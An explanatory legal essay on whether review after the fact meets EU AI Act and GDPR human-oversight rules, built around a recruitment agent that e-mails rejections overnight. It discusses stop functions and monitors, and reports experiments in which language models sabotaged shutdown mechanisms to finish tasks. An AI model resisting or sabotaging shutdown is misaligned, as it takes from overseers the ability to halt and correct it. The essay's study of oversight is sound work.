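# Whether Review After the Fact Satisfies Legal Requirements for Human Oversight of AI Systems

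## What the laws require and where the timing question arises

In AI law, human oversight means that people can monitor an AI system and correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires it for the AI systems that the Act permits but regulates most strictly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses the same concern by protecting the person affected, and restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. For most systems, neither law states whether the overseer must be able to intervene while the system is working or may review its work afterward. This question matters more when software acts by itself than when it produces a score and a person then acts on it.

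An employer might use an AI agent to handle applications for a job. Overnight the agent works through 400 applications, and at 02:00 it e-mails 320 rejections that no recruiter has seen. At 09:00 a recruiter reads the log and can write to anyone the agent wrongly rejected. The question is whether this counts as human oversight in law. The recruiter is a natural person who has a record of what happened and can correct mistakes, but she cannot do so until seven hours after the rejections were sent.

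### Four moments at which a person can act

The employer could place a human at other points in that night's work. Before the agent starts, someone can set advance limits, meaning rules, permissions and escalation conditions. For example, the employer might let the agent reject only applicants who lack a licence the job requires, and have it hold everyone else for a recruiter. Some authors call this anticipatory oversight. Under prior approval, the agent prepares its 320 rejections but may not send them until a recruiter agrees. Live intervention means that a person changes, blocks or stops what the system is doing while it runs. A recruiter on a night shift might notice at 02:01 that the agent is rejecting every applicant with a foreign degree, and halt the run. The recruiter's work at 09:00 is review after the fact, in which she examines decisions that have already taken effect and may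 correct or reverse them.

Prior approval and live intervention can both keep a rejection from reaching a candidate, but they have different results when the human does nothing. If the recruiter is asleep, an agent that needs approval sends no e-mails, while an agent overseen through live intervention sends all 320.

The line between live intervention and review depends on what counts as a single action. Suppose the night-shift recruiter halts the agent after 40 e-mails have gone out. She has intervened live in the run as a whole and saved 280 candidates from an unchecked rejection. But she can review the other 40 rejections only after they have been sent, as her colleague does at 09:00, though sooner.

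Lawyers have begun to make similar distinctions, though not always with the same boundaries. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published in In Principle, Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners classifies oversight as *ex ante*, real-time or *ex post*, depending on whether the overseer becomes aware of what the system is doing before, while or after its output affects the world. *Ex ante* oversight can therefore come after the system has produced its output, as long as nobody has acted on it yet. A recruiter who reads the list of 320 names before the e-mails go out is overseeing *ex ante* in his sense. His real-time oversight differs from live intervention because the overseer watches the effect happen but cannot prevent it, whereas live intervention includes the power to block or stop.

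### Agents, providers, deployers and high-risk systems

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with outside tools, without human approval of each step. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent splits a goal into sub-tasks, uses external software such as databases or e-mail, carries out the intermediate steps by itself, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan in response to results. The paper's taxonomy of common agents includes one, very close to the example, that screens CVs against job requirements, ranks candidates, schedules interviews through a calendar and drafts the rejection e-mails.

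The AI Act has no legal category "agent". It regulates AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines by their ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that definition and the one for general-purpose AI models are enough to cover agents, so the ordinary rules apply to them. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition may not capture what agents do autonomously. Sending an e-mail, for example, is not on the Article 3(1) list of outputs. Nannini and colleagues see no gap, because the definition also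 includes outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and agents do this when they use tools. The question hardly matters for the recruitment agent, because a rejection is a decision on any view.

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives both definitions. In the example, the software company that sells the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is both. Under Article 25, an employer is also both if it takes a general office assistant that is not high-risk and uses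 it to sort job applicants, because this changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one.

The Act attaches its strictest duties, including human oversight, to high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws such as those on medical devices, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, exam marking, biometric identification and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of an employment use.

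The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft treats tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. A tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because material influence on an employment decision may suffice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). An employer therefore cannot count on avoiding the high-risk class by adding a recruiter at the end. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) are marked as a draft for consultation, so they are not yet binding. But an agent that rejects candidates by itself is much easier to classify than the borderline cases in the draft, and Nannini and colleagues class recruitment agents as high-risk without reservation.

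### Article 14 in outline

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Under paragraph 2, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways.

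Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build a stop control into the agent's dashboard and instruct the employer to have a trained recruiter check a sample of rejections.

Paragraph 4 has the most detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

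- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or else disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

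Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, the technology that picks a person out at a distance by face or gait. The deployer may take no action on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act therefore specifies when review must happen for this technology. It has no such rule for recruitment, where the timing depends on the general wording of paragraphs 1 and 4, chiefly "in use", "reverse" and "intervene", whose meaning is disputed.

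Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be *able* to do. *In Principle* points out that the Act does not expressly require a system that refuses to run unsupervised. The timing question therefore has two parts, which are easy to confuse because the same night's work raises both. The first is whether the software company must build an agent that a recruiter could stop at 02:01. The second is whether the employer was allowed to run the agent at an hour when no recruiter was there to stop it. Article 14 addresses the company directly, but the employer's duties are in Article 26.

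### What falls on the deployer, and what the GDPR adds

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how it operates. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months, and inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, which in the example means all 400 applicants. None of these duties specifies a time of day, and paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Wojdyło finds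 a larger gap in Article 26, which, read literally, specifies who must oversee the system but never requires the deployer to have the oversight done. He calls this an essential defect of the Act, but concludes that the duty exists because the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures and the deployer must follow those instructions.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person about whom a decision is made, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of a product. Broadly, Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, subject to exceptions that carry their own safeguards. It applies regardless of the software's risk class, so an agent outside both annexes of the AI Act can still take a decision that Article 22 covers, and a high-risk system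 may never take one. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 alongside Annex III among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers, so the 320 rejections need two separate analyses. Under the GDPR, the analysis depends on whether a human took a meaningful part in the decision, and hence on when the decision was taken.

### When the rules start to apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The whole block of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the recitals,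 the duties were postponed because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

The amendment left the wording of both articles alone. Its list of changes passes from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which marks amended passages and follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows none in that article. Several changes elsewhere do bear on oversight:

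- The Commission's task of writing guidelines on the Act now expressly includes Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15. Guidance on the timing of oversight could come by this route.
- For Annex I products, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, and so of Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not extend to recruitment or the other Annex III uses.
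- Machinery leaves the direct reach of Article 14. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- The words "Agentic AI" now occur in the Act, in a new Annex XIV. They form part of a code that describes which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. No definition comes with them, and no duty.

Since Article 14 does not yet apply, no authority has enforced it, and no regulator or court has had to decide in a concrete case whether a 09:00 review satisfies it. Every reading of its wording is therefore untested. Even after December 2027, Article 14 will not cover some agents. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of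 the same type and model are exempt on the same condition. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a recruitment agent in 2027 could therefore keep using it without Article 14 ever applying, provided its design does not change significantly. That condition may not hold for long if the supplier regularly replaces the underlying language model.

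The GDPR has no such waiting period. It has applied since May 2018. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except for two articles on data processing. Candidates who receive a rejection at 02:00 can already invoke Article 22.

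## The case that a human must be able to step in while the system runs

On one reading of Article 14, a person must be able to change, block or stop a high-risk system while it is running, and reading the log afterwards is not enough. The weaker version of this reading requires only the software company to act, by building in the means to intervene. The stronger version also requires the employer to have someone available to use them. The Act's wording supports the weaker version well, but it is much less clear that it supports the stronger one.

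### The argument from the text

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". If legislators had cared only about checking results, they would not have needed to mention use. The European Commission's non-binding summary, printed above the text, also describes Article 14 as requiring systems that allow human oversight "during their operation".

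"In use" is ambiguous, though. An employer that switches the agent on in January and retires it in December has it in use all year, and a recruiter who reads the log every morning oversees it during that period. Her review falls outside the period only if "in use" means the minutes in which the agent is processing applications. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the time from a system's first deployment until its retirement "provider runtime", and the time when the system is actively taking in data and producing outputs "deployer runtime". Reading daily logs falls within the first but not the second. The paper does not set out to interpret the Act's terms, so its distinction clarifies the two possible meanings of "in use" without settling which one applies. Paragraph 1 alone therefore cannot establish that a human must be able to step in while the system runs.

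Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and nobody can prevent what has already happened. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, also read the Act's aim for oversight as primarily to prevent harm rather than to protect human autonomy. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, writes in her commentary on Article 14 that paragraph 2 treats the overseer as a "fail safe" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A fail-safe is needed when the ordinary safeguards have failed, and it is of little use if it acts only after the damage is done.

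Baum and Laux count oversight as real-time if a person can intervene before the individual output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the agent had held its 320 rejections until 09:00 and a recruiter had reviewed them then, Baum and Laux would still class her check as real-time oversight, though delayed. Because the e-mails went out at 02:00, her review can change how the agent treats the next batch of applicants but can no longer affect the decision to reject this one.

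But the wording of paragraph 2 is "prevent *or minimise*". A recruiter who reopens a wrongly rejected application seven hours later has reduced the harm, and if she corrects the agent before its next run, she prevents that night's errors. The argument from prevention is therefore strong where the harm is complete immediately, but weaker where a prompt correction almost restores the candidate's position.

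The stop function is harder to reconcile with review after the fact, since nobody can interrupt a run that has finished. Perez observes that paragraph 4(e) is the only provision in the Act that requires providers to build in a capacity to halt. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, treat the stop as the natural end of oversight. Once someone has halted the system, there is nothing left to supervise, and the records are then used for error analysis. On this reading, Article 14 covers supervision but not the later analysis.

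The drafting history also gives this reading a little support. According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Parliament wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance. The exception was dropped during the negotiations, but the requirement of a halt "in a safe state" remained. They give the example of software that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, where simply switching it off could be fatal. The legislators therefore knew that stopping a system can be dangerous, and they responded by regulating how it stops instead of removing the requirement that it can be stopped. The opening words of paragraph 4, "as appropriate and proportionate", still qualify that requirement, and the opposing reading relies on them.

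Recital 73 also supports the view that a human must be able to step in while the system runs, though a recital explains a law's purpose and cannot create a duty by itself. The recital, which Griesel and Matschak cite under its earlier number 48, calls for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that is responsive to the human operator. A system can respond only while it is running. The recital also mentions mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene to avoid harm. But it qualifies these measures with "where appropriate", and its opening calls for people to be able to address a system's impacts over its whole lifecycle, which includes the time after a decision.

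The last textual argument is that other articles of the Act already provide for review after the fact. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically, Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep those logs, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. If a recruiter could satisfy Article 14 by reading the log the next morning, that article would seem to add little to these duties, and lawyers avoid interpretations that make a provision redundant.

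This argument shows that Article 14 requires more than record-keeping, but not that a human must be able to step in while the system runs. Articles 12 and 26(6) ensure that a log exists, but neither requires anyone to review it and correct wrong decisions. Article 72 concerns the provider and the system's overall performance, so it does not directly help a rejected candidate with a foreign degree. A competent recruiter with the authority to reverse that rejection would add a safeguard that these articles do not provide, even if she only reviewed decisions after the fact.

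### What commentators say about timing

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the clearest statement in favour of live control in *Regulating AI Agents*. They write that meaningful oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and, where necessary, override them. They take this from the general literature on oversight, before they discuss the Act. Their account of Article 14 itself is more guarded and fits the weaker version of the reading. They call the article a functional and relatively non-prescriptive standard, within a framework that generally aims to preserve the *possibility* of human intervention throughout a system's use.

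Griesel and Matschak are less committed than their account of the stop button suggests. They submitted their article in April 2024 and worked from the provisional text of the Act. In their view, that text leaves open whether oversight has to happen in real time or whether this depends on the system. Nor do they find any general requirement that a person validate an output before it takes effect. The Commission's White Paper of 2020 had listed several forms of oversight:

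- validation by a person before an output takes effect
- review afterwards, with the power to revise the decision
- monitoring in real time, with the power to intervene or switch the system off
- limits built in at the design stage

Griesel and Matschak agree with critics who say that the legislators missed a chance to specify how often and to what extent people must be involved. In 2020 the Commission listed review afterwards as one form of human oversight, which counts against the view that the law requires live intervention.

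Fink's position is also broader than the "fail safe" remark. Universiteit Leiden's *Human in the loop* (2026), a summary of her work, reports that her chapter on Article 14 organises effective oversight around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The list does not include timing. In a podcast that the same page describes, she explains that a "human in the loop" may be an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can press stop, and that each role demands something very different. Her description of the overseer supports an argument for live control, but she does not limit oversight to live control.

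Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, treats "when" as one of three questions about oversight, alongside "what" and "by whom". She was writing about the Commission's original proposal, which the legislators later amended. Griesel and Matschak cite her for a division of labour in which providers act at the design stage and deployers act "during the operation" of the system. Perez names her among the commentators who noticed that the Act requires a stop function but has no rule for using it. Neither point establishes a duty to monitor the system constantly. There is thus broad agreement that the system must allow human intervention, but much less support for requiring someone to be there at all times to intervene.

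### A stop function that nobody is watching

Suppose the agent's dashboard has a working stop button, but the employer's staff go home at 18:00 and the agent runs at 02:00. Whether this arrangement complies depends partly on whose compliance is in question.

Article 14 governs how the provider designs and supplies the system. The Parliament had proposed requiring deployers to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 to the extent that they control a high-risk system. Griesel and Matschak report that this proposal failed in the final negotiations. Deployers were left with the duty to assign suitable people, without any rule on how many.

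Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but that deployers need not implement them. They describe the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, combined with a duty to suspend the system when a risk appears. They think the duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Wojdyło, as described above, draws the opposite conclusion from the same duty. Perez is closer to Wojdyło because he thinks deployers must ensure that oversight happens in practice, largely through the provider's instructions.

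The disagreement matters less when the instructions are specific, because the software company that writes them then decides, in practice, how much live oversight the employer must provide. If they require a recruiter to be on duty whenever the agent can send rejections, an employer that leaves the agent unattended is clearly not following them. But a rejected candidate has little to complain about under Article 26 if the instructions require only a daily check of the log.

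The company has a commercial reason to ask for little oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be costly and can undermine the main attraction of agents working by themselves. But the company must ask for some, because paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds a similar imbalance in the rule on automation bias. The Act focuses mainly on providers, although the setting in which people use a system also contributes to the bias.

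*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contractual penalties that secure human oversight, gives the shortest argument that an unwatched override button satisfies Article 14 itself. According to the paper, Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. This reading fits the wording of paragraph 4, which lists what the human must be able to do.

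The best answer to it is the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, and that providing for it at the design stage is not enough. In their view, a provider can demonstrate this only with continuous, action-by-action records of people exercising their authority. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the demand for competence, training, authority and support as implying both causal power over the system and access to the knowledge needed to use that power well. A sleeping recruiter has the power in a formal sense, but she does not know what the agent is doing.

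Baum and Laux would not count her as an overseer either, because their definition requires someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene. They also explain why it matters that somebody is watching even on nights when nothing goes wrong. The output on such a night is the same whether or not anyone is watching, but a defective output would have been stopped only because someone was watching.

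People can fail to press a stop button even when they are standing next to it. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. The button was marked and anyone was allowed to press it, but nobody did until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. A recruiter who has to notice a pattern of rejections on a dashboard faces a harder task, because the danger on the escalator was visible and pressing the button took no expertise.

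The outcome could therefore depend on how an authority tests for compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, with empirical tests of whether oversight works, which are expensive and depend on context. The recruitment agent would pass a checklist with the item "stop function present", but it would fail a test that inserted faulty rejections into the 02:00 run and measured how long someone took to halt it.

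The unwatched button probably satisfies paragraph 4(e) as a feature of the product, but it is doubtful that it satisfies paragraph 1 if the company designed the agent to run overnight and gave nobody a realistic chance to intervene. That assessment would change, without anyone having to sit up all night, if the agent alerted an on-call recruiter and held the e-mails until she answered.

The employer's position is easier because Article 26(5) obliges it to suspend the system once it has reason to consider that the agent presents a risk. An employer that never looks may never have such a reason, although it would then be neglecting its duty to monitor. In the example, the duty to suspend arises at 09:00, when the recruiter sees that every applicant with a foreign degree has been rejected, and she must then stop the next run. Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension,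 what evidence a suspension requires or when the system may restart.

He also examined some 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents. Two language models from different laboratories coded each case independently under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The figure does not measure how well the Act would work, because the database covers incidents that people noticed and reported, and most of the systems were probably never subject to anything like Article 14. But it does make it hard to assume that someone will generally step in. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests that until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human can really intervene. For now, an employer that wants to be able to stop a system while it runs has to write that into its agreement with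 the supplier.

### Whether anyone can stop an agent in time

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that Article 14 requires a working stop but doubt that agents can have one. They argue that a kill switch shuts a system down when specified events occur, so somebody has to foresee those events, and an agent in a new situation may cause harm in a way that nobody listed. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none. They add that agents work at superhuman speed, sometimes in groups that delegate to one another, and that people have a limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions. They think paragraph 4 rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

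In the opening example, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office in 2025. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money over the month. A trigger for shutting the machine down would have been difficult to specify in advance, because each sale was unremarkable on its own.

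This objection is strongest against switches that trip automatically. The stop button in paragraph 4(e) is for a person, who can act on something that nobody predicted. If a recruiter sees forty rejections in a row go to applicants with foreign degrees, she can press the button even if no one has written a rule about foreign degrees. She needs enough time to react and a display that makes the pattern visible. Software may help with both. Perez cites a study of agents that drift towards a violation through small steps, each of which looks sensible. A monitor in that study detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. This is one result in a research setting, but it suggests that a useful trigger can be set to respond to a pattern rather than an exact event.

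Reaching a safe state is also less of a problem than the objection implies, at least for some agents. Paragraph 4(e) requires that the system can halt safely, which is less than restoring everything to how it was. When a recruiter halts the agent at 02:01, the unsent e-mails stay unsent. That is a safe state for those candidates, even though nobody can recall the e-mails already sent. The rollback problem applies more to the power to "reverse" in paragraph 4(d). Other agents are harder to halt safely. An agent that has withdrawn a job offer from one candidate and not yet made it to another may do more damage by stopping there than by finishing. Perez describes this kind of problem in process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in steps. He puts agents in a category of their own, partly because their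 work runs across models, tools and cloud services, and a halt at one point may leave the activity running at another.

The agent may also resist being shut down. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions made most models more likely to resist. Perez acknowledges that such scenarios are stylised and don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Even so, a provider would be unwise to rely on instructing the agent to stop when asked.

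A person can stop an agent even if the model does not follow an instruction to stop. Perez explains that a model that "sends an e-mail" only produces a request, which a conventional program with access to the e-mail account carries out. Someone can revoke that program's credentials or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. Nannini and colleagues conclude that oversight mechanisms for agents must include external constraints as well as instructions. Such constraints are close to those in Recital 73, which the system itself cannot override, so the recital is more practical for agents than it might first appear.

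The remaining objection is speed. If the agent can send 320 e-mails in four seconds, a stop button is useless even if the recruiter is watching. The provider can release the e-mails slowly, or hold them for an hour after showing her the list. Nannini and colleagues describe a refinement in which the agent suspends only the steps that depend on a held action and continues with the rest. It could keep screening applications while the rejections wait. Much of the objection therefore concerns agents as companies now build them. Perez's incident data supports this in part. Where an agent caused harm and a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop it. For deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, it was mostly the legal authority.

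### Whether an agent that nobody can oversee may be sold

None of these remedies will work for some agents. Defenders of the live-intervention reading can reply that such agents may not lawfully be sold as high-risk systems. A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's essential requirements before placing it on the market, and difficulty in meeting a requirement does not excuse a failure to meet it.

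Nannini and colleagues apply this reasoning to high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Such an agent might build up memory across sessions, or find new ways to combine its tools, until it no longer behaves like the system the provider assessed. A provider that cannot detect the change cannot show that the agent still satisfies the rules on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale. They conclude that these agents cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They say providers should at least take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess the agent when it strays beyond set limits.

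Nannini and colleagues presented this conclusion in April 2026 as the current legal position, but since the July postponement it applies to a recruitment agent only from December 2027. It is also too narrow to support the reply, because traceability and drift do not determine whether a person can stop an agent. An agent can leave a complete record and still act too fast for anyone to intervene, and one that drifts badly may still have an effective stop button. The principle that a provider bears the consequences if it cannot meet a requirement still applies, but it helps only if live intervention is required for the system in question. Nannini and colleagues do not think it always is, and they make the form of oversight depend on the risk that remains after other safeguards. When that risk is unacceptable, they consider review afterwards insufficient for irreversible actions, among which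 they include e-mails to third parties.

Under paragraph 3, the provider can build measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take, and the words "when technically feasible" apply only to the first route. So a stop may still be needed even if the provider cannot build one into the agent itself. The provider might have to instruct the employer to keep control of the e-mail account and to cut off access when something goes wrong. On this view, technical difficulty would excuse the lack of a stop only if the employer could not provide one either. The supplier of a recruitment agent would find it hard to argue that neither route is available, since all 320 rejections pass through an account that the employer controls.

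Gardhouse and colleagues instead think these difficulties show that the Act suits agents badly and that policymakers will have to change their approach. Some systems support their view. Baum and Laux discuss a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any person to correct it, although someone can set the braking thresholds beforehand. Cars have their own approval rules, but safety software in an electricity grid could raise the same problem under the AI Act. Requiring live intervention without exception would keep such software off the market because it reacts faster than a person can, which is hard to reconcile with an article meant to prevent harm.

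## The case that review after the fact can be enough

Article 14 can also be read to mean that when a person must be able to act depends on the risk. On that reading, safety software in an electricity grid could run faster than anyone can follow, as long as people control it in some other way. Review after the fact could provide that control for decisions that someone can still correct. Whether the recruiter's 09:00 check satisfies the law would then vary from night to night, depending on what she can still do for a candidate the agent wrongly rejected.

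### The wording of paragraphs 3 to 5

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and paragraph 4 qualifies all five of the overseer's abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate". If every high-risk system needed somebody watching it live, those words would have little effect. In a detailed legal argument for later review, published in In Principle, Wojdyło takes proportionality to determine how intensive a measure must be, and appropriateness to determine whether it suits the kind of system. For example, people might check a low-risk system only at intervals, while a highly autonomous system with serious effects might need constant real-time monitoring.

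The recruitment agent compares poorly because it sends 320 rejections without asking anyone, and under paragraph 3 more autonomy calls for more oversight. Proportionality can allow review after the fact, but not necessarily for this agent.

The word "reverse" in paragraph 4(d) is more specific. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Nobody can reverse an output before it exists, so legislators must have expected some human control to come after the system produces its result. If the system only advises, that control can still come before the output affects anyone. A recruiter whose tool lists 320 names, for example, can reverse its output before any candidate hears of it. But if an agent sends the e-mails itself, she has no such chance, and reversing its output can only mean undoing something that has already happened.

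If the same words were read strictly, so that people had to be able to disregard, override or reverse every output, the Act would ban high-risk systems whose outputs are irreversible. Wojdyło points out that these include many medical devices and systems for critical infrastructure. He avoids this result by reading paragraph 4(d) as a set of alternatives. Where people can reverse the outputs, he would accept review after the fact, even if it covers only selected cases, such as those the affected person contests. He adds that regular spot checks of other cases would be good practice. Where people cannot reverse the outputs, he would require that someone be able to examine each case before the output takes effect and decide not to use the system for it.

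Wojdyło gives the example of software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it flags for cheating. A student removed by mistake has lost the exam, even if a reviewer finds the mistake the next day. An invigilator must therefore be told before each removal, early enough to look at the case. Wojdyło thinks this is realistic for exams but may be very difficult in critical infrastructure.

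Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. This supports the view that review after the fact can be enough for other systems, since legislators could have required prior confirmation for those too. Nannini and colleagues likewise regard human intervention before a decision as an absolute duty only under paragraph 5. For the other Annex III systems, they let the risk assessment determine the form of oversight.

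The contrast is good evidence that the employer need not have a recruiter approve each rejection. It is weaker evidence about live intervention, because a person can watch a run and halt it without approving anything. Despite paragraph 5, paragraph 3 could still require prior approval where the risks are high enough, as Wojdyło accepts. Baum and Laux give another reason to doubt that approval is the general rule. A person who must sign off on a decision is part of it, whereas an overseer is outside it and can intervene without taking part in every case.

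The drafting history also ties the timing of oversight to a decision's consequences. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper listed review afterwards as one form of oversight and gave the example of a credit card application, which a system could refuse at once if a human could review the refusal later. For a refusal of social security benefits, the White Paper suggested that only a human might take the decision. It did not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that people can usually wait for a credit card, while someone without benefits may have nothing to live on in the meantime.

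The Commission was writing about high-risk applications, which it proposed should always include recruitment, so it did not limit later review to harmless software. But the White Paper was a consultation document, and the Act does not contain its list. The White Paper is therefore much weaker evidence of what Article 14 accepts for recruitment than of what "human oversight" could mean in 2020.

### Letting the remaining risk decide

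Nannini and colleagues have worked out how a provider of agents could apply such a rule. They distinguish three forms of oversight: retrospective (reviewing actions after the fact), real-time (monitoring and intervening while the agent acts), and continuous (ongoing monitoring of the system). For the recruitment agent, these might be reading the log at 09:00, holding or halting rejections during the night, and following rejection rates from week to week. A provider may need all three, so relying on morning review for individual rejections would not remove the need for the weekly figures.

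Whether review after the fact is enough depends on residual risk. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify the risks the agent poses to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce them through design and testing, and assess the risk that remains, throughout the system's life. Nannini and colleagues conclude that Article 14 does not require prior approval if the remaining risk is acceptable without it. If an action is irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, review after the fact is not enough on its own. The provider must then add ways to intervene in time, such as a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions, an undo function where feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

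Irreversibility therefore does not by itself rule out later review. An agent cannot unsend an e-mail acknowledging a job application, but such a message harms nobody, so a weekly check would be enough. Nannini and colleagues also treat a serious effect on fundamental rights as a possible ground for earlier intervention, separate from irreversibility. If an agent rejects every applicant of one ethnic origin, an unacceptable risk might remain even if the employer reinstates them all the same day.

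They would apply this assessment to each action, so the same type of decision could need different oversight on different occasions. In their example, a credit score near the loan threshold needs closer oversight than one far from it, because an error is more likely to change the outcome. A recruitment agent could similarly leave clear cases for review in the morning and hold back candidates just below the cut-off. According to the paper, no software for controlling agents at runtime does this yet. The provider should also document the consequences of *not* acting, since an invitation that waits for approval may arrive too late to be useful.

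A weakness of this approach is that the provider carries out the risk assessment itself and gains commercially from asking for little oversight. The Act also does not define how much remaining risk is acceptable. A market surveillance authority could disagree with the provider's assessment, but perhaps only after the agent has been in use for months.

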